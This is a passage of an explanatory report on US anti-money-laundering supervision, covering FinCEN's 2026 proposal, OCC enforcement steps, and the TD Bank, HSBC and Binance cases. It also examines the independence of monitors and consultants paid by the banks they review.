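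Countries face a looser outcome test. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards on money laundering, gives each country two sets of ratings. One covers technical compliance, or whether the country has the right laws and powers. The other covers effectiveness in 11 areas, such as supervising banks, prosecuting launderers and confiscating their money, on a scale of high, substantial, moderate and low. In 2016 FATF rated the United States high on pursuing terrorist financing and low on preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. The low rating fits what Findley and colleagues had found in their email study.

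FATF's assessors read statistics and case files and interview officials and firms. They do not know how much laundering takes place in a country either, so an effectiveness rating is an informed judgment rather than a detection rate. The rating covers a whole country, which makes it too coarse for an examiner judging one bank. But FATF does assess laws and results separately, so a country cannot use good laws to hide poor results.

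### The proposal of April 2026

The current US program rules contain no standard for an effective program, according to FinCEN's (2026) summary of its proposal. FinCEN has tried to write one several times. In September 2020 it asked for comments on a definition that would have required a program to address the bank's risks, comply with the reporting and recordkeeping rules, and supply information that is highly useful to the government. The last requirement would have needed evidence from outside the bank.

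Congress passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act soon afterwards, and in July 2024 FinCEN proposed a rule to implement it. The proposal drew 86 public comments. Many banks already assessed their risks and feared that the new requirements would add a box-checking exercise. Others objected that the wording on resources did not clearly let them move staff away from low-risk customers, and no commenter defended that wording. FinCEN has now withdrawn the 2024 proposal.

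The replacement, published on April 10, 2026, copies the Act's wording that banks should direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. It also gives firms 12 months to prepare instead of six. It covers 11 kinds of financial institution, including casinos and brokers, but its new limits on supervision apply only to banks.

Under the proposal, a program is effective if the bank establishes and maintains it. To establish a program, a bank must have the four pillars, with a compliance officer based in the United States. Its controls must include a process for assessing risk, which the bank must update promptly when its risks change significantly. A bank that takes on a new line of business and ignores the risks that come with it may no longer have an established program, even if the old one was sound.

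To **maintain** the program, the bank must implement it "in all material respects." FinCEN's examples of failure include controls that staff do not carry out regularly because the bank lacks the resources, and monitoring systems that miss large volumes or whole types of transactions.

The proposal would place no new limit on enforcement against a bank that has failed to establish a program. If a bank has established one, FinCEN could penalize it under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. The same test would apply to a significant supervisory action, which means a written communication in which the regulator identifies a problem and expects the bank to take major corrective steps. An examiner could still make informal suggestions. Criminal liability would not change, and the limit would not cover violations of separate duties, such as filing reports.

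Tern River would get little protection. Its outdated risk assessment could count as a failure to establish an adequate program, and its unmonitored wires closely match FinCEN's example of failed implementation.

A bank agency would have to notify FinCEN at least 30 days before taking a significant supervisory action under authority delegated by FinCEN. It would send the relevant parts of the draft report, the examiner's working papers and the information the bank had supplied. The agency would have to consider FinCEN's views but would not have to follow them. It could shorten the notice period if it needed to deal with an unsafe practice. FinCEN asked for comments on whether to limit the requirement to banks with $10 billion or more in assets, or to let banks request the consultation.

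FinCEN cannot use this rule to limit what the bank agencies do under their own statutes, so the agencies' own parallel proposals matter. The FDIC, the OCC and the NCUA issued a joint proposal in April, according to K2 Integrity (2026), a consultancy. The Federal Reserve separately made a similar one on July 7. All of these were still proposals when Morrison Foerster reviewed them on October 26, 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Since FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after it becomes final, examiners will work under the current rules through most of 2027 at least.

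### Does the proposal measure results?

In FinCEN's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had long asked banks to measure success by "the volume of paperwork" rather than by their ability to stop illicit finance.

But the proposed definition of an effective program covers only design and implementation. It drops the 2020 idea that a program must supply highly useful information. Alder Bank, with its complete policies and diligent staff, would have a good claim to be effective. Birch Bank, with its outdated program, would probably fail the requirement to establish an effective program. Examiners would rank the two banks as they do now.

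FinCEN says it does not want to permit "paper programs" that meet the requirements on their face without getting better at detecting laundering. Its example is a bank whose own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk, but that keeps treating those customers as low-risk. The rule would catch that bank, but it would be less useful against Alder, whose testing never revealed a problem. FinCEN also tells examiners not to replace a bank's reasonable judgment about risk with their own, which could make Alder's plausible but mistaken risk assessment harder to challenge.

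Results matter later, when FinCEN's director decides whether to act against a bank or reviews another agency's plan to act. The director must then consider whether the bank has given law enforcement highly useful information or done other innovative work with demonstrable outputs. Birch could point to its nine convictions. FinCEN receives the reports and works with the police who use them, so it is better placed than a visiting examiner to judge their value. That is a good argument for consulting FinCEN, but the consultation helps only after someone has found a problem, and a bank that looks fine on paper may never have its results considered.

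The proposal could still improve results indirectly. If banks stop worrying about isolated errors in low-risk files, they can move analysts to riskier accounts. FinCEN expects total compliance spending to stay about the same and achieve more, but it asked commenters whether it was right to think that giving banks more discretion would improve their reporting. The proposal includes no seeded tests or replayed cases that could later show whether reporting improved, although a bank could add them to its independent testing.

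As written, the proposal does more to raise the threshold for enforcement than to measure results. How much it raises the threshold is less clear. Examiners already treat isolated lapses lightly, and agencies could still act on serious breakdowns. The change would matter most for problems in between, which an agency might currently order a bank to fix before they spread. Tern River's 14 untrained wire employees could be such a case if the bank had no other faults. An examiner might see their lack of training as an early warning, but would have to show a significant or systemic failure before demanding major changes under the program rule.

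## From a finding to a consent order

When the examiner finishes the report on Tern River, the FDIC still has to decide what action to take. It could tell the bank to connect its wire system to the monitoring software, then check at the next visit that the bank has done so. It could also issue a public order, fine the bank or, in an extreme case, end its deposit insurance. The other bank agencies have similar tools. *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters*, a staff manual that the OCC revised in August 2026, describes that agency's tools. It says staff should start with the least intervention that is reasonably necessary and escalate if the bank doesn't fix the problem, though they can skip steps when circumstances warrant.

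### The steps

An examiner can offer a supervisory observation, which the bank is free to ignore. A **matter requiring attention** (MRA) is a more serious, private written finding that goes to the bank's board, and the bank must correct the problem. An MRA is not an order, but a bank that leaves one open risks stronger action from its regulator.

The OCC can then use a private memorandum of understanding, which looks much like a formal order but is not binding. It can also send a private notice of deficiency, which generally gives the bank 30 days to submit a plan. The manual suggests this notice for BSA problems that do not legally require an order.

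A formal agreement is public. If the bank breaks it, the OCC can impose fines but cannot ask a court to enforce it. In September 2025 the OCC signed one with a national bank over its BSA compliance and its checks on foreign banks, according to Orrick's *OCC announces enforcement actions for October 2025, including one formal agreement* (2025).

Federal courts can enforce a cease-and-desist order. When the bank's board agrees to the order, it is called a consent order and has the same legal effect. If the board refuses, an administrative law judge holds a hearing and recommends a decision to the Comptroller. The bank can appeal the Comptroller's decision to a federal court of appeals.

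| OCC step | Who decides | Public? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | Examiners | No | The OCC accepts the bank's correction |
| Notice of deficiency | The OCC | No | Substantial compliance with the bank's plan |
| Memorandum of understanding | The OCC and the bank's board | No | Substantial compliance |
| Formal agreement | The OCC and the bank's board | Yes | Substantial compliance |
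| Consent order | The OCC and the bank's board | Yes | Substantial compliance |
| Cease-and-desist order without consent | The Comptroller, after a hearing | Yes | Substantial compliance or a successful appeal |
| Fine | The OCC | Yes | Payment |
| Limit on growth | The OCC, as part of an order | Yes | The end of the order, or an earlier decision by the OCC |
| Receivership | The OCC | Yes | Nothing; the receiver sells the bank or winds it up |

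"Substantial compliance" means the bank has met the essential requirements, even if some minor ones remain. This standard is new. A week before the OCC revised its manual, it still required a bank to comply with every article of an action, unless the remaining ones had become outdated or moved into a new action (OCC, 2026).

The OCC may appoint a receiver for a bank that willfully violates a final cease-and-desist order. Under a 1992 law, the OCC must also hold a hearing on revoking a national bank's charter if a court convicts the bank of money laundering. No large bank has lost its charter this way.

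### When an agency must issue an order

Most of these steps are optional, but in 1986 Congress took away some of the agencies' discretion over BSA programs. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(s), a bank agency "shall" issue a cease-and-desist order if it determines that a bank has done either of the following:

- failed to establish and maintain the required compliance procedures
- failed to correct a problem with those procedures that the agency had previously reported to it

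Read literally, the law could force an agency to issue a public order over a trivial problem that a bank was slow to fix. The agencies therefore explained in 2007 how they apply it and replaced that explanation in August 2020. According to the Federal Reserve's announcement of the new version, *Federal banking agencies issue joint statement on enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act* (2020), isolated or technical violations generally do not lead to a mandatory order.

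Under the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Requirements* (2020), which the Federal Reserve sent to its examiners, an agency issues an order if the bank has no adequate written program or has not put its program into practice. A defect in a single pillar can be enough if it makes the program ineffective, for instance when highly suspicious transactions go unreported or insiders are involved.

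The agency can base an order on an uncorrected problem only if it had already told the bank in writing that it had to fix substantially the same problem. The agency can hold off if the bank has made good progress on a repair that takes a long time, such as replacing a computer system.

The FDIC would have to decide whether the missing wire data made Tern River's whole program inadequate. If it found the program otherwise sound, it could report the problem and give the bank time to fix it. But if the bank had done nothing about the wires by the next examination, the FDIC would have to issue an order.

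The mandatory-order law does not bind FinCEN. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would give it a say in the bank agencies' more serious cases. Money Laundering News' *Regulators Provide Greater Transparency into BSA/AML Enforcement Process* (2020) reports that FinCEN, like those agencies, promised in 2020 not to base enforcement on guidance alone.

### New limits on findings

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to restrict when examiners may issue an MRA. Their final rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on November 2, 2026. Examiners may now issue an MRA only for a violation of a banking-related law, or for imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule expressly counts AML laws as banking-related.

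Financial harm is a poor test for money laundering, because a launderer's deposits can be profitable for years. AML findings will therefore rest mostly on violations of law, and the agencies intend to issue MRAs only for "substantive" ones. A violation is substantive if it is systemic, is part of a pattern, involves misconduct by insiders, or does more than minimal harm to the bank's finances, records or customers. OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026) announced a further proposal to add the distinction between substantive and technical violations to the OCC's regulations.

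Tern River's unmonitored wires would still justify an MRA, since the gap covered a whole line of business. A weakness that breaks no rule yet, such as a compliance team too small for next year's planned growth, would probably be only an observation. The examiner cannot turn an observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it over several examinations in a row.

Some commenters objected that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this did not match their experience as supervisors. Even if the agencies are right about financial risk, the objection is stronger for money laundering, because bad loans eventually show up as losses in a bank's accounts, while undetected laundering may never show up.

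The rule could also weaken the mandatory-order law. That law requires an agency to act on an uncorrected problem only if the agency reported it earlier, so if examiners report fewer problems that banks must fix, fewer will lead to orders. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and estimates that banks will probably save more than $100 million a year as a result.

The agencies are also revisiting old findings. In February 2026 the OCC told bank chief executives that it was reviewing its outstanding MRAs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the FDIC is ending its two older categories of findings and will convert open ones to MRAs or close them. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine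 "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

### What TD Bank left unmonitored

In October 2024 TD Bank, the US retail arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to launder money. The Justice Department said the bank's monitoring system left out 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. The bank did not monitor most checks or any domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries payrolls and bill payments.

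Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. One network brought large amounts of cash to branches and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Prosecutors said that senior executives held the compliance budget flat while the bank's profits and risks grew.

TD agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to the Justice Department, $1.3 billion to FinCEN, $450 million to the OCC and $124 million to the Federal Reserve. The authorities credited some of these payments against one another, so the total came to about $3.09 billion. TD pleaded guilty under the general conspiracy statute, which does not trigger a hearing on the bank's charter.

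The OCC also capped the combined assets of TD's two US banks at about $434 billion, their level on September 30, 2024. The cap does not cover TD's other businesses, such as TD Securities, as Banking Dive pointed out.

### TD's consent order, article by article

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) has 20 articles. TD's directors signed it without admitting or denying the findings, although the bank was pleading guilty in the criminal case.

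**Oversight committee (Article III).** Within 15 days the board must appoint a compliance committee of at least three people. Most of them must be directors who do not work for the bank. The committee meets at least quarterly to oversee the bank's compliance with the order.

Under Article IV, the bank has 120 days to submit an action plan that lists each correction, its deadline and the person responsible. It must wait for the OCC's examiner-in-charge to state in writing that the agency does not object, and it needs the same clearance for any significant change. It then reports progress every quarter. Other articles require outside consultants to review the program and past transactions.

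**Growth and spending (Articles VI to VIII).** The asset cap lasts until the OCC ends the order, though the OCC can suspend the cap temporarily in unusual circumstances. If TD misses its final deadline, the OCC can make it cut its assets by up to 7 percent, and by up to another 7 percent in each further year. If TD has $434 billion in assets, the first cut could be about $30 billion. Before paying a dividend, the board must certify that the repairs have enough money and staff. TD also needs the OCC's clearance to open a branch.

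**Staffing (Article IX).** TD must have a qualified BSA officer at all times. To appoint a new one, the board must send the OCC its reasons and a card with the candidate's fingerprints. The board reviews staffing levels every year, and the bank must consider BSA compliance when it evaluates senior managers and business-line managers.

**Monitoring (Article XIII).** This article deals most directly with the original failure. TD must check that data from every product, service and transaction reaches its automated systems. It must identify anything those systems do not cover and review it manually. Senior managers must approve any change to the software's rules or thresholds and report it to the board. TD must also notify the board promptly of any backlog of alerts and send the OCC a copy of that notice within ten days. If Tern River had followed these rules, it would probably have found the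 missing wire data, and its board would have known that staff had made the software less sensitive.

**Validation (Articles XIII and XX).** People independent of the monitoring system must test its models and settings. The OCC must then verify that each correction works, after enough time has passed to show that it lasts, which is one reason such orders run for years. A bank might install new software in six months, but that is too soon to know whether its staff will still keep up with the alerts two years later.

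These requirements are demanding, but they mostly concern the design and implementation of the program. No article sets a target for the share of suspicious transactions that TD must catch.

Much of the text is standard. OCC (2024) used nearly identical wording for another bank's committee and action plan that year, with a 90-day deadline. Similarly structured orders continued into 2026. In June, a Texas bank converting to a national charter agreed to quarterly progress reports, a new risk assessment and stronger independent testing, according to Orrick's *Texas bank consents to OCC BSA/AML order* (2026). Future orders may be shorter, because the OCC's August manual warns staff against putting process ahead of substance.

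TD told investors in 2025 that it expected testing and validation to continue through 2026 and 2027, and the review of old transactions to finish in 2027. On that schedule, the OCC's order and the asset cap will last beyond 2026. TD's two monitorships will also last beyond 2026, since one runs for three years under the plea agreement and the other for four under FinCEN's order, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *TD Bank*. The OCC's order requires TD to complete every corrective action, but the agency's new standard of substantial compliance may allow the order to end earlier.

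### HSBC's 83 findings

Examiners reported problems at HSBC's US bank for years before their agency acted. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced this history in *U.S. Vulnerabilities to Money Laundering, Drugs, and Terrorist Financing* (2012).

In 2003 HSBC promised its supervisors at the time, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and New York State, that it would improve its AML program. The OCC took over in 2004, when the bank obtained a national charter, and released it from that agreement in 2006. From 2005 to 2010 OCC examiners issued 83 MRAs about the bank's AML program, but the OCC took no formal or informal enforcement action until 2010.

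HSBC built up a backlog of 17,000 unreviewed alerts. It failed to monitor wire transfers worth $60 trillion a year, as well as $15 billion in banknotes it accepted from its foreign affiliates over three years. It rated Mexico low-risk until 2009, despite the country's well-known drug trade. The OCC issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2010, after learning that law enforcement was investigating. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion, and prosecutors said drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank.

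The mandatory-order law had been in force throughout, but it applies only after an agency "determines" that a program has failed or that a bank has left a reported problem uncorrected. The subcommittee found that the OCC had examined HSBC's business units one at a time without judging the program as a whole. Examiners had also recorded failures of entire pillars as MRAs when they could have cited violations of law. The OCC could therefore write dozens of critical findings without making the determination that would have required an order.

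The subcommittee recommended that the OCC cite a violation whenever a bank fails to meet any minimum requirement of the program. It also criticized the agency for treating AML as a consumer compliance matter rather than a safety and soundness matter. Under the 2026 rule, an examiner could still cite a backlog like HSBC's as a systemic violation, but Congress has not removed the discretion that let the OCC wait.

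### What makes a penalty change behavior

Before 1985 the government brought few cases under the BSA, and many banks did not take reporting seriously. In February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks, mostly Swiss. It paid a $500,000 fine. The case drew strong interest from the press and Congress, partly because the bank had also exempted businesses linked to a local crime family from its cash reports.

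Dozens of other banks soon reported their own violations to the Treasury. Later that year Crocker National Bank, a large California bank, agreed to pay $2.25 million. Banks filed hundreds of thousands of currency transaction reports a year in the early 1980s and several million a year by the end of the decade.

The fine was trivial for a bank of that size, so the amount can hardly explain the reaction. Bankers probably learned that the government was now willing to prosecute and that a respectable bank could be convicted of a crime. The admissions of 1985 are better evidence of the penalty's effect than the later rise in reports, which had other causes too, including the laws of 1986 and the program rules of 1987. The admissions do not show that banks became better at finding criminals, because banks must file currency transaction reports whether or not they suspect a crime.

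The less likely a penalty is, the larger it must be to deter a bank. Suppose a bank saves $20 million a year by understaffing its monitoring. If the chance of a penalty is 2 percent a year, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to make the saving unprofitable on average. If the chance is 20 percent, the penalty only has to exceed $100 million.

HSBC's penalty was large, but it came after years in which findings had few consequences, and it equaled only about a month of the group's 2011 pretax profit. A fine also does not guarantee that a firm will improve. UBS Financial Services, a broker, paid $14.5 million in an earlier FinCEN case, and in August 2026 FinCEN fined it $125 million for willful violations, as Morrison Foerster reports.

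An asset cap works differently because its cost grows the longer a bank delays. It also suited TD's case. Acting Comptroller Michael Hsu blamed the bank's "persistent prioritization of growth over controls" in the announcement of the order (OCC, 2024). TD planned to cut its US assets by about 10 percent to make room for new lending under the cap. But a cap does not guarantee a quick repair. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets in 2018 over a fake-accounts scandal and did not lift the cap until June 2025. A cap also puts little pressure on a bank that has no plans to grow.

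### Who benefits from secrecy?

The public learned about HSBC's 83 MRAs because a Senate subcommittee obtained the examination files. Banks generally may not disclose examination reports. Under the OCC's manual, they also may not reveal private enforcement actions, with limited exceptions.

There are good reasons to keep examination findings confidential. Managers may speak more openly with examiners if they know the conversation will stay private, and depositors could panic over a finding they misunderstood. In AML work, publicity could also help criminals, who might send money through Tern River if the FDIC announced that the bank did not monitor its foreign wires.

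The objection to secrecy is that it protects weak supervisors as well as banks. While the OCC was adding to HSBC's list of findings, investors and journalists could not ask why it had not acted, because they could not see the findings. Secrecy may also make delay comfortable for both sides, since the bank avoids embarrassment and the agency avoids a dispute. GAO and the agencies' inspectors general can read confidential files, but they do so only if someone decides to start a review.

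Secrecy is much easier to defend while a gap is open than after the bank has closed it. After a few years' delay, the agencies could publish how many AML findings each bank had received and how long they had stayed open. The Federal Reserve did something similar after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, when it released its confidential letters to the bank and disclosed that 31 findings had been open. But weak AML programs rarely cause banks to fail, so they seldom prompt that kind of review.

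The OCC made its standards more public in August 2026 by releasing its manual on MRAs for the first time (OCC 2026), but the MRAs themselves remain confidential. If their number falls under the new rule, the public will not be able to tell whether banks have improved or examiners are requiring them to fix less.

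## Monitors and consultants paid by the firm they check

TD Bank's settlements require it to hire consultants to review its AML program and past transactions, and to accept two monitors who check whether it fixes the problems. This suits the agencies because they can't spare enough staff to work inside one bank for years, and because TD, as the offender, pays for all of the work. But consultants and monitors who depend on banks for their income have a reason to soften their criticism.

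### Who hires, who pays and who can dismiss

A **monitor** is an outsider whom a firm must accept as part of a settlement, usually of a criminal case. The monitor checks for some years whether the firm keeps the promises it made. An **independent consultant** does a specific job that a regulator has ordered, such as reviewing past transactions. The **auditor** does the independent testing that every bank's program needs, even if the bank has done nothing wrong.

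| | Monitor | Consultant under a regulator's order | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The agency, usually from the firm's candidates | The bank, usually subject to the regulator's objection | The bank |
| Who pays | The firm | The bank | The bank |
| Who reads the report | The agency and the firm | The regulator and the bank | The board, and examiners on request |
| Who can dismiss | The agency | The bank, usually with the regulator's clearance | The bank |

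Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking AML and sanctions laws. Under its consent order with FinCEN (2023), it had 30 days to propose at least three candidates for monitor, in order of preference. FinCEN could pick any of them or reject them all, and could take applications from the public if it decided Binance was not proposing people in good faith. The monitor serves for five years, though FinCEN can end the term early or extend it by up to a year. Binance may not hire the monitor's firm for two years afterwards, or discuss doing so in the meantime.

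The two-year ban keeps Binance from tempting its monitor with a future contract, but other companies will need monitors too. Accused companies normally propose the candidates, so a consulting firm with a reputation for harshness could lose work. Bloomberg Law's *Binance Monitor Must Build an 'Army' for Unique Compliance Role* (2023) reported that Binance's outside lawyers led the interviews with candidates. One of those lawyers had been a senior Justice Department official during the monitorship of HSBC. Ellen Zimiles, who had monitored Standard Chartered, told the publication that the job is "a partnership with a little bit of a hammer."

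The auditor depends on the bank more than the other two outsiders do. Examiners still do less of their own testing where an auditor has already tested, as the examiner did with Tern River's currency reports.

### How a lookback works, and where it can go soft

A lookback review re-examines past transactions to find those for which a firm should have filed a suspicious activity report. Suppose the FDIC orders Tern River to hire a consultant for a lookback of the foreign wires that its software never received.

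The consultant first decides what period the review will cover. It could start when Tern River bought the smaller bank 18 months ago, but that would leave out older failures if the smaller bank had also monitored its wires badly. The order against Binance set the period in advance, from January 1, 2018 to December 31, 2022.

The next question is how much to read. Tern River has 120,000 foreign wires from 2,000 customers. If the consultant reads the files of 400 customers chosen at random, there is a one-in-five chance that they include the phone shop that sent $600,000 straight on. The consultant can use such a sample to estimate how many reports are missing, but not to find them all, so the consultant runs all 120,000 wires through software and reads the ones it selects.

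The selection rules matter most, and an outsider would find them hard to judge. Suppose the phone shop received its $600,000 in 40 wires of $15,000. A rule that ignores wires below $25,000 would miss all 40, and the consultant could still truthfully report that it had screened every wire. The bank could reasonably defend the higher cutoff, since a lower one produces more false alarms.

Analysts then read each alert and discard the harmless ones. Michael Cherkasky, HSBC's monitor, told Bloomberg Law that this manual work makes lookbacks expensive. If the rules select 6,000 of Tern River's wires and each takes two hours at $200 an hour, the reading costs $2.4 million. A consultant paid by the hour earns more from a broad review, while the bank pays more for it, so lookbacks can also become broader than necessary. After the 2008 financial crisis, federal regulators made large mortgage companies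 hire consultants to review their foreclosures. The consultants collected close to $2 billion before regulators halted most of the reviews in 2013.

Finally, the bank files the late reports. Binance had 90 days after the consultant's report to file, with one automatic 60-day extension. It had to file any report that the consultant, the monitor or FinCEN recommended, so its managers could not overrule them. But the consultant's report was not due until May 2025, so police might learn of a transaction from early 2018 more than seven years late. The money would be long gone by then, though an old report can still connect a suspect to an account.

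FinCEN also had 30 days to amend the proposed scope and method of Binance's lookback. That is the right time to intervene, because a reader of the final report can't see the transactions the review left out. But the order also let the monitor, with FinCEN's approval, conduct the lookback personally, which would leave no independent outsider to supervise it.

How much a lookback finds also depends on what counts as a violation. In August 2012 New York's bank regulator accused Standard Chartered, a British bank, of hiding about $250 billion of transactions for Iranian clients. The bank said that transactions worth less than $14 million had broken the sanctions rules then in force.

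### What Deloitte, PwC and Promontory changed

The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates state-chartered banks and many foreign banks' New York branches, brought cases against three consulting firms between 2013 and 2015.

In 2004 Standard Chartered agreed with New York State and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to hire an independent consultant, and it chose Deloitte's financial advisory unit. Deloitte drafted a recommendation about "cover payments," a way of sending dollars between banks that could hide who was paying whom. According to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*, New York's Department of Financial Services found that Deloitte removed the recommendation from its final report mainly because the bank objected. A senior Deloitte employee had also sent the bank confidential reports about other Deloitte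 clients. In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and stay out of certain New York consulting work for a year.

PwC reviewed old wire transfers for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ in 2007 and 2008. In the eleventh month of the twelve-month job, its team learned that bank employees had been falsifying information on transfers involving sanctioned countries, Compliance Week reported. This threatened the whole review, because PwC was searching for names that the employees had been told to leave out. PwC wrote in a draft that it would have used a different approach had it known. DFS found that, at the bank's request, PwC replaced this warning with a statement that the instructions to employees would not have affected the completeness of its data. PwC paid $25 million in August 2014 and accepted a two-year suspension from certain new work.

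Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ paid New York $250 million in June 2013 over 28,000 transactions, according to Reuters' *PwC settles with New York regulator over work with Bank of Tokyo*. The bank later announced that it would pay another $315 million over its instructions to PwC and its disclosures to the regulator.

In March 2009 Promontory Financial Group, whose founder had once headed the OCC, agreed to advise Standard Chartered on sanctions and "regulatory relations issues," according to the sanctions specialists' association ACSS. In 2010 the bank's lawyers hired Promontory to identify, collect and review old transaction records. After two years, DFS concluded that Promontory had softened and removed wording in reports for regulators, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers and sometimes on its own initiative. In August 2015 Promontory agreed to pay $15 million and to take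 no new consulting work requiring the department's approval for six months.

### The consultants' defense

All three firms could point to limits in the findings. Deloitte stressed that DFS had found no evidence that Deloitte knew of, helped or concealed any violation by the bank. Posner (2014) notes that the regulator apparently found no violation of law in PwC's case. Promontory at first rejected the accusations and prepared to go to court. When it settled, it acknowledged only that some of its work had not met the department's current requirements for consultants. The law firm Vedder Price, which discloses that it has referred clients to Promontory, calls Promontory a highly regarded firm in *Understanding the Promontory Agreement*.

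It is hard to punish a consultant for failing to meet standards of independence that nobody had written down. Only Deloitte was carrying out a review that a regulator had required. PwC's client had begun its review voluntarily, and Promontory was working for the bank's lawyers. Consultants also routinely show drafts to clients, who may catch a wrong date or account number.

This is a stronger objection to the penalties than a defense of the reports. PwC and Promontory knew that regulators would rely on their work, and a reader who saw only PwC's final version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its data. The three cases show that well-known firms softened their reports in work for two large banks, but not how often consultants do this, because DFS chose whom to investigate.

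New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) turned its agreement with Deloitte into a code of conduct for consultants hired under its orders. The bank and consultant must disclose any work they did together in the previous three years. The final report must name everyone at the bank who commented on the substance of a draft, and both sides must keep a record of any recommendation the bank rejected. DFS meets the consultant at least monthly and can do so without the bank present. These rules cost little, and they would have revealed the recommendation Deloitte deleted.

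In November 2013, after the foreclosure reviews, the OCC issued guidance on consultants that its enforcement orders require banks to hire. The bank must examine a consultant's expertise, resources and conflicts of interest before hiring it, and the OCC reviews the choice and can object. The OCC also reviews the contract and work plan and monitors the work, but the bank remains responsible for correcting its own problems. Neither New York nor the OCC stopped banks from choosing and paying the consultant.

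### The fight over HSBC's monitor report

Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, became HSBC's monitor under the bank's 2012 settlement with the Justice Department. The department would not let him give work to firms with conflicts involving HSBC, so he founded a new firm, Exiger. He found problems serious enough to extend outside oversight to nearly a decade, according to Bloomberg Law.

Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer with a complaint against the bank, asked a federal court in New York for the monitor's report. In January 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered the release of an edited version. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed, arguing that publicity discourages candor and helps criminals, which are the usual reasons given for keeping examination findings secret.

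They won in July 2017. The appeals court held that the public had no right to see the report as a court document, because the judge had no continuing role in supervising the settlement. Prosecutors could therefore agree to postpone charges, receive a monitor's findings and drop the case without the findings becoming public.

Journalists at BuzzFeed then tried the Freedom of Information Act. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had not adequately shown what harm disclosure would cause, and sent the case back to a lower court.

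### Fewer monitors since 2025

In May 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told its prosecutors to impose a monitor only when the expected benefits outweigh the costs. They must consider the risk of another serious crime, whether a regulator already provides oversight, how good the company's compliance program is, and whether the company can test it without help. The policy also caps monitors' hourly fees, requires a budget, and calls for the monitor, the company and prosecutors to meet at least twice a year.

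An earlier Justice Department memo focused on how to select monitors and called for a committee of prosecutors to consider candidates. The new policy responds to a real complaint, since a firm can't easily refuse a monitor's request for more work. But existing oversight is a weak reason not to appoint a monitor if that oversight failed to prevent the crime, as the OCC's did at HSBC.

The department also reconsidered existing monitorships. It removed monitors from the British bank NatWest and the shipbuilder Austal, according to *Binance nears deal to drop U.S. oversight requirement following US$4.3B settlement* (Brownell, 2025). *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* (Weiss, 2026) reports that a judge let the department end a monitorship at the mining company Glencore in March 2025, and that the department later dropped the monitor requirement for Boeing.

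### Two monitors at Binance

The Justice Department and FinCEN each chose their own monitor for Binance in 2024, though the company's chief compliance officer had expected one to serve both agencies. The Justice Department appointed Frances McLeod, a founding partner of the consulting firm FRA, for three years. Her job is to evaluate how effective Binance's compliance programs are, according to *Binance*, a page on FRA's website. FinCEN selected Sharon Cohen Levin of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell for five years. FinCEN also suspended $150 million of Binance's penalty, and Binance must pay that amount if FinCEN decides that the company has broken its promises.

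By September 2025 Binance was negotiating with prosecutors to drop McLeod's monitorship, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). Fortune (2026) reported in February that Binance's own investigators had traced more than $1 billion to entities tied to Iran between March 2024 and August 2025. Binance fired at least five of the investigators, but says it did so for reasons other than their findings.

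Binance also disputes the scale. Its review found that about $126 million had reached wallets linked to Iran through several other wallets, and that no account had traded directly with an Iranian entity (Daodu, 2026, *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*). In January 2026, Binance removed a Hong Kong payments company at the center of the reports.

Both monitors were in place for most of this period, but what they knew is unclear. Casten and Meeks (2026) and eight other members of Congress wrote to the agencies and both monitors, citing press reports that Binance had blocked many of Sullivan & Cromwell's requests for information. Blumenthal (2026) asked FinCEN for the monitor's reports and for any discussions about ending the monitorship early. In June, Schiff (2026) and three other senators complained that the agencies had not given Congress a meaningful answer.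 They also raised a possible conflict of interest, because Binance has business ties to a crypto company backed by President Trump's family, and Trump pardoned Binance's founder in October 2025.

In the spring, the Treasury reminded Binance to give the monitor critical records promptly, according to the crypto publication Unchained. It also asked for records and employee interviews to investigate possible sanctions violations, as Bloomberg Government's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026) reported. Binance said it was committed to cooperating with the monitor.

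Daodu reports that the Justice Department's monitor was still in place in September 2026 and that the monitor's term runs until May 2027. The FinCEN monitor's five-year term runs until 2029 unless the agency ends it early. In October the Justice Department was reviewing whether Binance had complied with its 2023 settlement and investigating possible sanctions violations, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Prosecutors had not charged Binance or accused it of breaking the agreement.

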